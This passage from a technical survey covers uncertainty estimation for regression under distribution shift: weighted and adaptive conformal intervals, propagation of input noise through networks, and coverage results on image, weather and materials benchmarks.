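Lou and Luo prove that, under pure covariate shift, the main effect of bad weights is at most the weight error multiplied by a measure of how much the score's distribution varies with the input. In the $N(0,X^2)$ example, the distribution of $|Y|/X$ does not vary with the input, so even bad weights would do little harm. Improving the network's predicted spread can therefore be an alternative to improving the weights.

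Their proof requires separate data for estimating the weights, which leaves fewer examples for calibration. Pournaderi finds that this separation isn't always necessary. With large samples and a correctly specified parametric model of the ratio, reusing the calibration inputs to estimate the ratio can make coverage less variable than using the true ratio would.

Kernel mean matching chooses weights without using classifier probabilities. It makes the weighted calibration inputs resemble the test inputs on a large family of smooth functions, while keeping each weight below a fixed limit. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) adds a selection step for test inputs with little calibration data nearby. It gives each test input a weight between 0 and 1, subject to a minimum average, then drops the inputs with low weights and repeats the matching on the rest. The coverage result applies only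 to the remaining inputs, so the answer rate matters here too.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that their approach reduced coverage error by more than half compared with existing methods on molecular data. Their method and proof are for classification, so this is not direct evidence about regression intervals, although the weights depend only on the inputs. Their theoretical bound is also loose. Even with perfect matching, an effective sample size of 368 allows a coverage error of up to 32 percentage points at 95% confidence.

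### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting cannot help when the calibration set contains nothing like the test inputs. A classifier would identify the 500 m² penthouse as a test input with near certainty. Without a cap, the penthouse's weight could be large enough to make its interval infinite, which at least shows that the calibration data are insufficient. A cap could make the interval finite, but its width would be based on errors for flats of 343 m² or less. Selective matching would probably exclude the penthouse and leave its valuation to a human.

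A change in the relation between inputs and target causes the opposite problem. Lou and Luo point out that the effective sample size can then look normal even though the guarantee fails. In the air-quality data, weighting could correct for a different mix of sensor responses in winter, but the calibration residuals would still reflect the old relation. Lawal and colleagues examine weighted intervals under both problems in an audit on engineering data.

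The exception is a change with a known structure, such as label shift, in which the mix of targets changes but the distribution of inputs for each target value does not. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes weights for this case. If expensive flats become a larger share of the market but flats at each price look the same as before, the weights can be ratios of price frequencies instead of ratios of input frequencies.

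### Gradual drift and new labels

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage without assuming covariate shift. They use total variation distance, $d_{\text{TV}}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let $Z$ be the full sequence of calibration and test examples, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the test example and calibration example $i$ swapped. With fixed weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1,

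$$(1-\alpha)-P\big(y\in C(x)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,d_{\text{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}$$

For exchangeable data, swapping two examples does not change the distribution, so the bound is zero. For independent data, $d_{\text{TV}}(Z,Z^i)$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the test example.

Suppose the Oslo market drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one sale to the next. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration sales, the bound on lost coverage is 10 percentage points. If each sale instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next one, the bound falls to 2 points, because old sales get little weight. This weighting also reduces the effective sample size to about 200.

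These weights depend on the order of the sales, not their features, so they can protect against gradual changes in how features relate to price. Ordinary coverage still holds if there was no drift. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues kept coverage close to 90% during a long period when the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below that.

The bound is not very informative for large, sudden shifts. In the bank example, the distance between the two populations is 0.52, so the bound allows a loss of 77 percentage points, although the actual loss was 7. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the residuals, which may change much less than the full examples.

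Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use each new target to adjust the next interval. Their method keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$ and sets the interval at time $t$ from the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past scores. It then updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the target and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and their step size of $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens later intervals. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

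If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the next interval is infinite and cannot miss. This keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates then gives, for any sequence of data,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With $\alpha_1=0.1$, the right-hand side is about $181/T$. After 1,000 predictions, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%, but after 10,000 it must be between about 8% and 12%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the stream. Very wide intervals in quiet periods could make up for narrow ones during a crisis.

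The method did better than that worst case when Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage in moving windows of about two years stayed within the variation expected if misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time. Intervals without the updates failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step size reacts faster to a shift but makes the interval widths less stable.

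The updates work only if the true target values keep arriving. An estate agent learns each flat's sale price soon after valuing it, but a bank that values flats for refinancing may never see a sale. In the air-quality example, the updates could continue only while the certified analyser stayed next to the low-cost device.

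## Corrupted inputs

Likelihood-ratio weights keep conformal intervals valid only if the relation between inputs and target stays the same. Corruption changes that relation, as when someone mistypes the size of a flat.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) count corruption of satellite images as covariate shift only to the extent that the label can still be recovered. Thin cloud may leave a forest recognisable but hide details needed to estimate its biomass.

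### A straight line with a noisy input

Suppose $y=2x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A network trained on clean data predicts $2x$ with a variance of 1. At test time it receives $z=x+u$, where the sensor error $u$ also has variance 1. The network predicts $2z$, so its error is $\varepsilon-2u$ and its mean squared error is $1+4=5$.

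Because the true input and the sensor error have equal variances, a recorded input of 2 comes from true inputs that average 1, with a variance of 0.5. The best prediction from the recorded input $z$ is therefore $z$ itself, with a mean squared error of $1+4\times0.5=3$. With the recorded input in place of the true one, the slope falls from 2 to 1 and the noise variance rises from 1 to 3, whereas covariate shift would change neither.

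| Predictor | MSE | Predicted variance | NLL | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, clean inputs | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 90% |
| Old network, noisy inputs | 5 | 1 | 3.42 | 54% |
| Same, with the variance corrected | 5 | 5 | 2.22 | 90% |
| Best predictor, noisy inputs | 3 | 3 | 1.97 | 90% |

The noise raises the old network's NLL by 2.00. About 0.55 of this is lost accuracy that retraining can't recover, because the noisy reading contains less information than the true input. Retraining on noisy inputs would recover 0.25. The remaining 1.20 is miscalibration, which wider intervals would remove without changing any prediction.

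Weighting the calibration data by likelihood ratios would not fix the low coverage. The errors on clean calibration data have a variance of 1 at every input, so with plenty of data, any weighting gives the same interval of ±1.645 and the same 54% coverage.

The share of lost accuracy that retraining can recover depends on how large the sensor error is compared with the spread of the inputs. If $x$ had a variance of 100, the best predictor's mean squared error would be 4.96, so retraining could recover almost none of the loss.

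A network that predicts a separate variance for each input can even become more confident when an input is corrupted. If small flats have more predictable prices than large ones, a 62 m² flat mistyped as 26 m² gets a narrower interval, centred on the wrong price.

### Passing the noise through a network

An engineer who knows the size of the sensor error can calculate the corrected variance without any noisy training data. Let $J$ be the gradient of the network's mean with respect to its inputs, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the input errors. For small errors, $f(x+u)\approx f(x)+Ju$, so the total variance is approximately

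$$\sigma^2(z)+J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$$

For the straight line, this gives $1+2\times1\times2=5$, which matches the old network's average squared error. But the expected squared error at a given reading $z$ is $3+z^2$, which is 3 at the average reading and 11 at a reading two standard deviations away. The corrected intervals are therefore too wide for ordinary readings and too narrow for extreme ones.

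Correlations between input errors also affect the variance of a prediction. If the prediction rises by 2 per unit of one input and falls by 2 per unit of another, independent errors of variance 1 in each input add 8 to its variance. If both inputs have the same error, as with a shared offset, the effects cancel.

*Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) extends the formula to uncertain weights. The output covariance then has a term for the inputs, a term for the weights, and cross terms for any correlation between them. The two can be correlated when a forecasting network uses its own predictions as later inputs, because errors in the weights carry into those inputs.

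The first-order formula fails when the gradient changes a lot within the likely range of the noise. *Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) uses the curve $x\sin x$ as a test problem. At the curve's peak of 7.9, near $x=8$, the gradient is zero, so the formula adds no variance, however noisy the input. With an input error of standard deviation 1, the function's values there average 4.7 and have a standard deviation of 3.7. The noise changes the average as well as the spread, an effect that *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) also illustrates with a trained image network.

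Rectified linear units cause a similar problem at their kinks. If a unit's input has mean $m=-0.5$ and standard deviation $s=1$, the gradient at the mean is zero. But the noise often makes the input positive, and the average output is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s)+s\,\phi(m/s)=0.20$$

with a standard deviation of 0.41. A second-order expansion would not help, because the unit's second derivative at the mean is also zero.

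Moment matching uses formulas instead of gradients to calculate the mean and covariance of a network's output. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, pass a mean vector and a covariance matrix through each layer in turn. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) derives exact formulas for several activation functions and reports results orders of magnitude closer to the true output distribution than those of existing methods. In deeper networks, these calculations usually treat the input to every activation step as Gaussian. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) points out that this is only an approximation after the first hidden layer.

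Better propagation describes more accurately how noise affects the existing network, but it doesn't improve the network's predictions. In the straight-line example, an exact calculation gives a variance of 5, whereas a predictor that accounts for the noise reaches 3.

### Networks that receive the noise level

Another way to propagate input noise is to sample many inputs around the measured value, run the network on each, and measure the spread of the outputs. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues compared this with first-order propagation on $x\sin x$, using input noise with standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The uncertainty attributed to the input rose with the noise under sampling but barely rose under first-order propagation, where the epistemic uncertainty grew instead.

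Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues conclude that propagation turns input uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Judging by their formulas, this appears to result at least partly from how they label the variances. They call the variance of the predicted means "input" and the average of the predicted variances "epistemic". In sampling, the means vary because the inputs do. In first-order propagation, each ensemble member seems to supply one mean and one propagated variance. The means then vary only because the members differ, and the input noise ends up in the average variance. The total uncertainty could still be reasonable, but the study doesn't report its coverage.

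Sampling around the reading has the same limitation as the gradient formula. It shows what the network would predict if the reading were disturbed again, not which true inputs could have produced the reading. For a reading of 2 on the straight line, the samples have mean 2 and variance 1, although the plausible true inputs have mean 1 and variance 0.5.

Errors-in-variables models instead treat the true input as an unknown quantity. *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (Martin and Elster, 2021) gives a Bayesian version for regression networks. The results depend heavily on the prior for the true input. In the straight-line example, a flat prior again gives a prediction of $2z$ with a variance of 5, while using the actual input distribution as the prior gives the best predictor, with a variance of 3. For Gaussian processes, *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval*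 (2020) notes that many methods consider input noise only at prediction time, and argues that training should ideally account for it too.

A network can also receive the noise level as an extra input and learn to use it. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) tested five approximate Bayesian methods this way. On both classification datasets, most of them stayed confident as the noise grew, while the ensemble's confidence dropped clearly. In regression, ensembles and dropout reacted most to the noise. But the researchers trained all the networks at one fixed noise level, so the networks could not learn the effect of changing it, and the results may reflect that choice more than the methods.

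### Raising the noise in steps

In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) add a variance estimate to an already trained network. They freeze a depth-estimation network and train a second network, using the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), to predict the variance from the image and the frozen network's depth map. They trained the second network on about 3,000 of the original 27,000 indoor training images. On ordinary test images, it had an NLL of −2.33, compared with −1.72 for an ensemble of five.

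They then added Gaussian noise to the images at seven levels, with $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The average predicted uncertainty increased with the noise. To find out why, they also gave the variance network the noisy image together with the depth map from the clean image. The increase was only slightly smaller, so most of it came from the noisy image rather than from changes in the depth map.

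This shows that the uncertainty rose, but not whether it rose as much as the error. Bramlage and Curio plot the uncertainty against the depth network's RMSE but do not report coverage or likelihood for each noise level. In a related test with flipped, blurred and recoloured images, they find that predictions of relative uncertainty were informative, but predictions of the absolute error did not generalise.

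Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, test their own method against ensembles, MC dropout and evidential regression on six standard tabular datasets. Their network splits the target vector into a length $R$ and a direction $d$, which should have length 1. The uncertainty score is

$$u(x)=\hat R(x)\,\big|\,\|\hat d(x)\|-1\,\big|$$

If noisy targets point in different directions, their average is shorter than 1 and the score rises. A single number has no direction, so Choi and colleagues duplicate it as $(y,y)$. If the target is always positive, like the strength of concrete, that vector always points the same way. Unless the targets are first centred, noise cannot shorten the average, and the score can only reflect how the direction output drifts on unfamiliar inputs.

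The experimental set-up lists noise levels from 0 to 5, but the published results cover only one, with a variance of 5 on every input. If the inputs were standardised, the noise was more than twice their normal spread. The table compares the typical error of Choi and colleagues' network on clean validation data with its error on noisy data, and gives each method's rank correlation between uncertainty and error under noise:

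| Dataset | Clean mean absolute error | Noisy RMSE | Rank correlation, Choi and colleagues | Ensemble | MC dropout | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 4.3 | 76 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Energy | 1.8 | 27 | 0.83 | −0.09 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Robot arm | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| Power plant | 3.5 | 387 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.65 | −0.07 |
| Wine | 0.55 | 5.4 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
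| Yacht | 0.05 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

Choi and colleagues report that their method's confidence fell clearly on all six datasets and the ensemble's on three (concrete, energy and robot arm). The confidence of MC dropout and evidential regression hardly changed. But the change in a method's average confidence does not show how well it ranks its errors. On the energy data, the ensemble's confidence fell but ranked its errors no better than chance, while dropout's confidence barely changed but ranked its errors well.

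The confidence scale also makes it hard to see how much the uncertainty grew. Choi and colleagues convert uncertainty to $e^{-Tu}$, with $T$ set so that confidence is at least 0.9 on the validation data. If the lowest validation confidence is exactly 0.9, an input with twice the largest validation uncertainty still has a confidence of 0.81. The errors grew by a factor of ten or more on most datasets and by about a hundred on the power plant data. The study reports no coverage for these six datasets, so even for the methods whose uncertainty rose, there is no evidence that it rose as much as the error. Dropout's RMSE on the noisy power plant data was 214. If its clean error was near 3.5, its almost unchanged uncertainty was far too small.

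Choi and colleagues report coverage for depth estimation on indoor images, with noise of a random strength added to each image. After the ensemble's uncertainty was rescaled on held-out images, its RMSE was within twice its estimated uncertainty for 93% of images, close to the 95% they aimed for. Their own method reached 88%.

However, that target applies to single Gaussian errors, and each error here is an average over an image's 4,096 pixels. If the uncertainty were correct and pixel errors were independent, the error for almost every image would be within twice the stated value. The results also pool all noise strengths, which can hide overconfidence on the noisiest images.

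### Blur, fog and other damage to images

Tests of calibration under graded blur or bad weather seem to be rare in depth and pose estimation. A researcher could run one for depth by computing coverage at each severity on the images from *RoboDepth* (2023). *RoboDepth* applied 18 corruptions at five severities to a standard set of driving scenes, producing 62,730 images, and 15 corruptions at four severities to indoor scenes.

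*Semi-Dense Matching Uncertainty Is Not Just Local Confidence* (2026) studies a related task, finding the same point in two pictures. Its model draws an ellipse of likely error around each match. When the researchers blurred one picture horizontally or vertically, the ellipses grew mainly in the direction of the blur. That is the right kind of change, but the result is qualitative and doesn't show whether the ellipses grew by the right amount.

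Stated uncertainty can be too small even when the inputs have no added corruption, so its size is worth checking. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models on 13 datasets without added corruption. Confidence ranked the errors quite well, but in the median case the errors were at least 2.4 times as large as the stated uncertainty. The mismatch was worst where the models were most confident.

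Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, found a ratio of 1.94 for one depth network on driving scenes. They corrected it to 0.96 without measured depths, by comparing the network's depths with those calculated from a pair of cameras. When they used the same correction constant on another driving dataset, the ratio was 1.4. A second sensor could help in the same way after a corruption that doesn't affect both sensors, though fog would probably degrade the camera pair too.

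In a classification study, Lehmann and colleagues simulated cloud and other damage to satellite images. Calibration got worse for all 16 image encoders as the damage became more severe, and neither temperature scaling nor ensembles prevented this. A Gaussian process in the last layer roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

### Training on corrupted inputs

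Training on noisy inputs can recover some accuracy and teach the network a suitable variance. In the straight-line example, a network trained with sensor noise of variance 1 learns to predict $z$ with a variance of 3. The next table shows what happens to this network and the old one at other noise levels, including levels absent from training:

| Noise variance at test time | Old network: MSE, coverage | Noise-trained network: MSE, coverage | Lowest possible MSE |
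|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 90% | 2, 96% | 1 |
| 1 | 5, 54% | 3, 90% | 3 |
| 4 | 17, 31% | 6, 76% | 4.2 |

Training on noisy inputs doubles the squared error on clean inputs and makes the intervals too wide. When inputs have four times the training noise, the noise-trained network is much better than the network trained without noise, but still overconfident. Training on a mixture of noise levels can help if the network can recognise the level. This is often possible from an image but rarely from a single sensor reading, so a tabular network may need the noise level as an extra input, with the level varied during training.

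This training may help little with a different kind of corruption. Suppose the sensor sticks at 0, the average input. Both networks then predict 0, with a mean squared error of 5. The noise-trained network covers 80% of targets and the old one 54%, but only because the noise-trained network's intervals were already wider. Zero is also the most common reading, so a single input isn't enough to detect the failure.

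Bramlage and Curio trained only the variance network on images corrupted by blurring and recolouring. The depth predictions stayed the same, so this training could correct the spread but could not change accuracy on corrupted or clean images. They then tested on horizontally flipped indoor images and on outdoor driving scenes, neither of which was in the training data. Before corruption training, the variance network gave a random flipped image a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one 79% of the time, compared with 97% for an ensemble. After it, detection improved markedly on both kinds of unfamiliar image.

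In another experiment, Bramlage and Curio trained four depth networks, each on a different alteration, such as flipping or blur. They then applied a variance network trained only on unaltered images. It separated altered images from ordinary ones least well when the depth network had been trained on that alteration, and better when the depth network's errors were larger. Its uncertainty therefore depended partly on whether the depth network could handle the alteration. A bank or laboratory could rank inputs by such uncertainty to pick out doubtful ones, but would still need targets measured under the new corruption to set the width of the intervals.

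## Comparisons on images, weather and molecules

Researchers know the type and strength of the noise they add to an image. But a new hospital, season or family of molecules can change the inputs in several ways at once, and nobody knows beforehand how much the errors will grow. Gustafsson and colleagues assembled eight image datasets, most with shifts of the second kind, and checked whether 90% intervals still contained 90% of the targets.

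### Six real image tasks

The datasets have between 6,592 and 20,614 training images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the task is to predict one number per image. Every method uses a ResNet34, a common image network. The five standard methods are fixed-width conformal intervals around a plain network's predictions, an ensemble of five plain networks, a mean-variance network, an ensemble of five mean-variance networks, and a quantile network.

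After training, Gustafsson and colleagues moved both ends of each method's intervals by a constant that put exactly 90% of the validation targets inside. The validation images came from the same population as the training images, so every method began the test with the right coverage. On two synthetic datasets without a shift, all five still covered 90% or 91% of the test targets. On the six real datasets, coverage was lower:

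| Target, and what changes | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Mean-variance | Mean-variance ensemble | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour pixels in brain scans, other patients | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Wealth from satellite images, other African countries | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Skin lesion pixels, Austria to Australia | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| Volume of a heart chamber, contracted to relaxed | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
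| Building pixels, US cities to rural Austria | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% |
| Cell nucleus pixels in tissue, other hospitals | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |

No method reached 90% on any of them. All five came fairly close on the wealth index and on the brain scans, which the researchers had split at random by scan. Tests with 80% and 95% intervals showed very similar trends. Small differences in the buildings row mean little, because four of the five methods had standard deviations of six to nine percentage points across training runs.

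The ensemble of mean-variance networks had the best coverage on the skin lesions, hearts and buildings, but the worst on the tissue images. Interval width probably contributed to both results. On the validation hearts, the ensemble's intervals averaged 40 units and the conformal intervals 47, yet the ensemble covered far more of the test hearts. Its predictions may have been more accurate, but its intervals probably also widened on the relaxed hearts, which the fixed-width conformal intervals could not do.

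On the tissue images, learning the widths seems to have made the intervals worse. The other hospitals had prepared and stained their samples differently. The plain network's fixed-width conformal intervals still contained 84% of the targets, so its errors cannot have grown much. The single mean-variance network's intervals contained only 59%. Even on validation images, they averaged 1,212 pixels wide, against 994 for the conformal intervals, although the two networks were about equally accurate. Intervals that adapt well to each image are usually narrower on average than fixed ones, so the variance output had apparently not learned which images were hard. It may then have given low variances to the unfamiliar stains.

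The plain ensemble kept 81% coverage on the same images. Its networks don't output a variance, so most of the interval width may have come from the constant from the validation set, which would make its intervals nearly fixed too. Gustafsson and colleagues say it is unclear why the input-dependent intervals did badly here. Across the datasets, coverage generally fell further where the plain network's error had grown more, but the tissue images were the clear exception.

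### When the targets leave the training range

In the synthetic datasets, the shift is a change in the range of the targets. Networks that learned to count cells in microscope images trained on images with 51 to 150 cells and were tested on images with 1 to 200. Others learned to estimate the angle of a chair from examples between 15 and 75 degrees, and were tested on angles from 0 to 90. Two more datasets leave the middle of the range out of the training data instead of the ends. On the cell images with the ends missing, coverage fell to 50% for the plain ensemble and 59% for the ensemble of mean-variance networks, with the other methods in between.

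These percentages depend heavily on how many test images lie outside the training range. If the test targets are evenly spread, and coverage inside the training range is still 90%, the coverage outside it follows from the published figures:

| Dataset | Test images outside the range | Overall coverage, five methods | Implied coverage outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, ends missing | 50% | 50–59% | 10–27% |
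| Cells, middle missing | 50% | 64–71% | 38–51% |
| Chairs, ends missing | 33% | 61–66% | 4–18% |
| Chairs, middle missing | 33% | 66–75% | 18–45% |

The intervals, then, missed most of the targets outside the training range. The mean-variance ensemble's intervals averaged 11 cells wide on validation images. At that width, the interval for an image of 198 cells contains the true count only if the prediction is within about five cells of it, but the training images had no more than 150 cells.

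Gustafsson and colleagues also widened the test range of the cell images in steps, and coverage fell at every step. It fell in the same way when they moved the test angles further into the gap in the chair data. But widening the range of the cell images also raised the share of test images outside the training range, from 21% at the first step to 34%, 43% and finally 50%. That alone would lower coverage, even if the networks did equally badly on all the images outside the training range. The cell-image results therefore don't show how quickly coverage falls with distance from that range.

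In the heart data, the distribution of targets also shifts. The training images show hearts at the end of a contraction, when the chamber is small, and the test images show them just before a contraction, when the chamber is large. If a blurry frame could show a volume of either 60 or 90 millilitres, 60 is more likely in the training set and 90 in the test set. The relation between image and volume has changed, so likelihood-ratio weights calculated from the images would not restore coverage. The rural aerial images probably contain fewer building pixels than the city ones, which would have a similar effect.

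The skin and tissue results are therefore more relevant than the cell counts to a user whose targets will stay in the same range. An average over the whole benchmark combines two problems, new kinds of images and new target values, and a method could handle only one of them well.

### Refusing unfamiliar images

Gustafsson and colleagues also tested selective prediction. In the main version, they fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the features that a mean-variance network computes for its training images. The network then makes a prediction for a new image only if the density of its features under this mixture is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the network would make predictions for 95% of the validation images.

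The published figures also allow an estimate of the coverage that the network would have had on the images it refused:

| Dataset | Coverage, all images | Images answered | Coverage, answered | Coverage, refused (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, ends missing | 54% | 54% | 89% | 14% |
| Chairs, middle missing | 69% | 65% | 91% | 29% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 85% | 82% | 66% |
| Hearts | 73% | 71% | 75% | 68% |
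| Buildings | 70% | 65% | 77% | 57% |
| Tissue | 59% | 91% | 60% | 52% |

On the synthetic images, the share answered was close to the share inside the training range, so the density identified nearly all the images that the network could not handle. The network refused 29% of the heart images, but these were only slightly harder for it than the ones it answered. It refused 9% of the tissue images, not many more than the 5% expected without a shift, although its intervals missed 41% of the targets.

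Other refusal scores did no better on the real data. One score, the distance to the ten nearest training images in feature space, raised coverage on the cell images with missing ends to 86% but lowered it on the buildings from 70% to 65%. Refusing the images on which the members of the mean-variance ensemble disagreed most lowered coverage on the hearts from 80% to 76%, because the estimated coverage on the refused images was 87%. Disagreement also widens an ensemble's intervals, so the intervals can be most likely to contain the target on the images where the members disagree most.

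Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that simple density models may be too crude for real images, but they leave the question open. Changing the number of Gaussians or neighbours made no consistent difference.

A second possibility is that the features lack information about what shifted. Training a network to count cells favours features that change with the count, which is what shifts in the synthetic data. It does not similarly favour keeping information about a stain or a camera, and losing that information would lead to the feature collapse described earlier. Spectral normalisation, which is meant to prevent this collapse, brought no significant improvement. That is some evidence against the explanation, although the constraint can be too loose to preserve much of the distance between inputs.

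The errors may also have grown on images that really are similar to the training images. In the heart data, an ambiguous frame can look the same in the training and test sets but have a different answer in each. No density score could identify such a frame, even with the better features that a more powerful network might have. The researchers left tests with other networks to future work.

### Temperatures from another season and climate

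In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released a much larger regression dataset of ten million weather records from about 8,000 stations. The task is to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground from 123 features, including forecasts from three numerical weather models. A network can therefore start from an existing forecast and correct it.

The training set has 3.1 million records from September 2018 to 8 April 2019, all from tropical, dry or mild temperate climates. Half of the evaluation set comes from the same months and climates, and the other, shifted half comes from snowy and polar climates between 14 May and 8 July 2019. The shifted half is warmer on average despite the colder climates, probably because it was recorded in the northern summer and the training data largely in the winter. The distribution of the targets changes along with the inputs, as in several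 of the image tasks.

Malinin and colleagues compared ensembles of ten boosted-tree models with a neural network for tables called FT-Transformer, which they used alone, with MC dropout and as an ensemble. The boosted trees also output a mean and a variance. To score accuracy and uncertainty together, they sorted the predictions from least to most uncertain and imagined an expert replacing the most uncertain ones with the true temperature. If $e_i$ is the error of the $i$-th prediction in that order and $r$ is the share of predictions kept, the score is the area under the resulting error curve:

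$$\text{R-AUC} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\le rN} e_i^2\,dr$$

Lower values are better. If the uncertainties were random, the remaining error would fall in proportion to the share replaced, and the area would be half the MSE. Dividing R-AUC by half the MSE therefore separates the quality of the ranking from the accuracy of the predictions:

| Method | RMSE in °C, ordinary → shifted | R-AUC, both halves | R-AUC ÷ half the MSE |
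|---|---|---|---|
| One boosted-tree model | 1.60 → 2.60 | 2.32 | 0.99 |
| Boosted-tree ensemble | 1.52 → 2.37 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| One FT-Transformer | 1.62 → 2.40 | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| FT-Transformer with MC dropout | 1.59 → 2.34 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| FT-Transformer ensemble | 1.51 → 2.24 | 1.17 | 0.63 |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 → 2.25 | 1.15 | 0.63 |

By this measure, a single boosted-tree model ranked its errors no better than chance. A few very large errors with low stated variances could explain this, because the score uses squared errors. The other methods ranked their errors about equally well, so most of the difference between their R-AUC scores comes from accuracy. For instance, the FT-Transformer ensemble improved R-AUC by 16% over a single network, and three quarters of that improvement came from its lower MSE.

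A second score measures how well the uncertainty separates acceptable predictions, defined as those within one degree of the truth, from the rest. For the boosted-tree ensemble, the total variance did this best. Disagreement between the models was better at telling shifted records from ordinary ones. It was higher for a random shifted record than for a random ordinary one 78% of the time, while the total variance was higher 66% of the time. Detecting unfamiliar weather and filtering out bad forecasts would therefore need different scores from the same ensemble.

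Malinin and colleagues also separated the effects of season and climate, using a development set of summer records from snowy climates. The boosted-tree ensemble's mean absolute error on these records was 1.61 degrees. Adding the missing climates to the training data reduced it to 1.55, adding the missing months reduced it to 1.45, and adding both reduced it to 1.40. Most of the error that the added data removed was therefore due to season. Researchers still use the weather data to test models under shift, for example in *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025).

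### How wide the weather intervals should have been

Both scores depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so they don't show whether the intervals were wide enough. Lakara, Seth and colleagues addressed this in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* by applying calibration metrics to the boosted-tree models.

They first compared the RMSE with the root mean variance, and the ratio was much closer to one for the ensemble than for a single model. The ENCE, which is the average relative gap between these two quantities across groups of predictions with similar variance, was 1.08 for the ensemble and 3.55 for the single model. The relative gap is at most 1 in groups where the predicted spread is too wide, so both models must have been overconfident in at least some groups. If they were overconfident in every group, the ensemble's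 errors were typically about twice its predicted spread, and the single model's about four and a half times.

Lakara and colleagues then combined ENCE with the variation coefficient $C_v$, which is the standard deviation of the stated spreads divided by their mean:

$$\text{LENCE} = \log\left|\text{ENCE}+\frac{1}{C_v}\right|$$

The combined score is meant to penalise a model that predicts the same spread for every input and is right only on average. But if the noise is constant, the correct model has a $C_v$ of zero and gets an infinitely bad score. Even on the weather data, the ensemble's $1/C_v$ of 2.58 is larger than its ENCE of 1.08. The combined score therefore mostly reflects how much the spreads vary, whether or not that variation matches the actual errors.

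Their third metric, LL-FU, is supposed to be a better uncertainty score:

$$\text{LL-FU} = \max\!\big(0,\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)\big)+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

On the development set, ranking by LL-FU instead of the total variance cut the ensemble's R-AUC from 1.27 to 0.58. The $x$ in LL-FU is most likely the observed temperature. LL-FU would then include the actual error, so it would rank the errors well, but nobody could compute it before the temperature is known. The paper describes $x$ as a prediction with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. But a single model's prediction is $\mu$ itself, so the last term would be zero and LL-FU would rank the records in almost the same order as the variance, which doesn't fit the single model's drop in R-AUC from 1.89 to 0.77.

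### Molecules and materials outside the training chemistry

Chemists often want predictions for compounds unlike any they have measured, so testing on a random split is especially misleading for them. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 1,375 tests from six materials datasets. In about a quarter of the tests, they left a whole cluster of similar materials out of training and tested on it. In the rest, the test materials came from sparsely populated parts of the data and had unusual structures or property values. They trained 12 graph networks with a combination of evidential regression and MC dropout.

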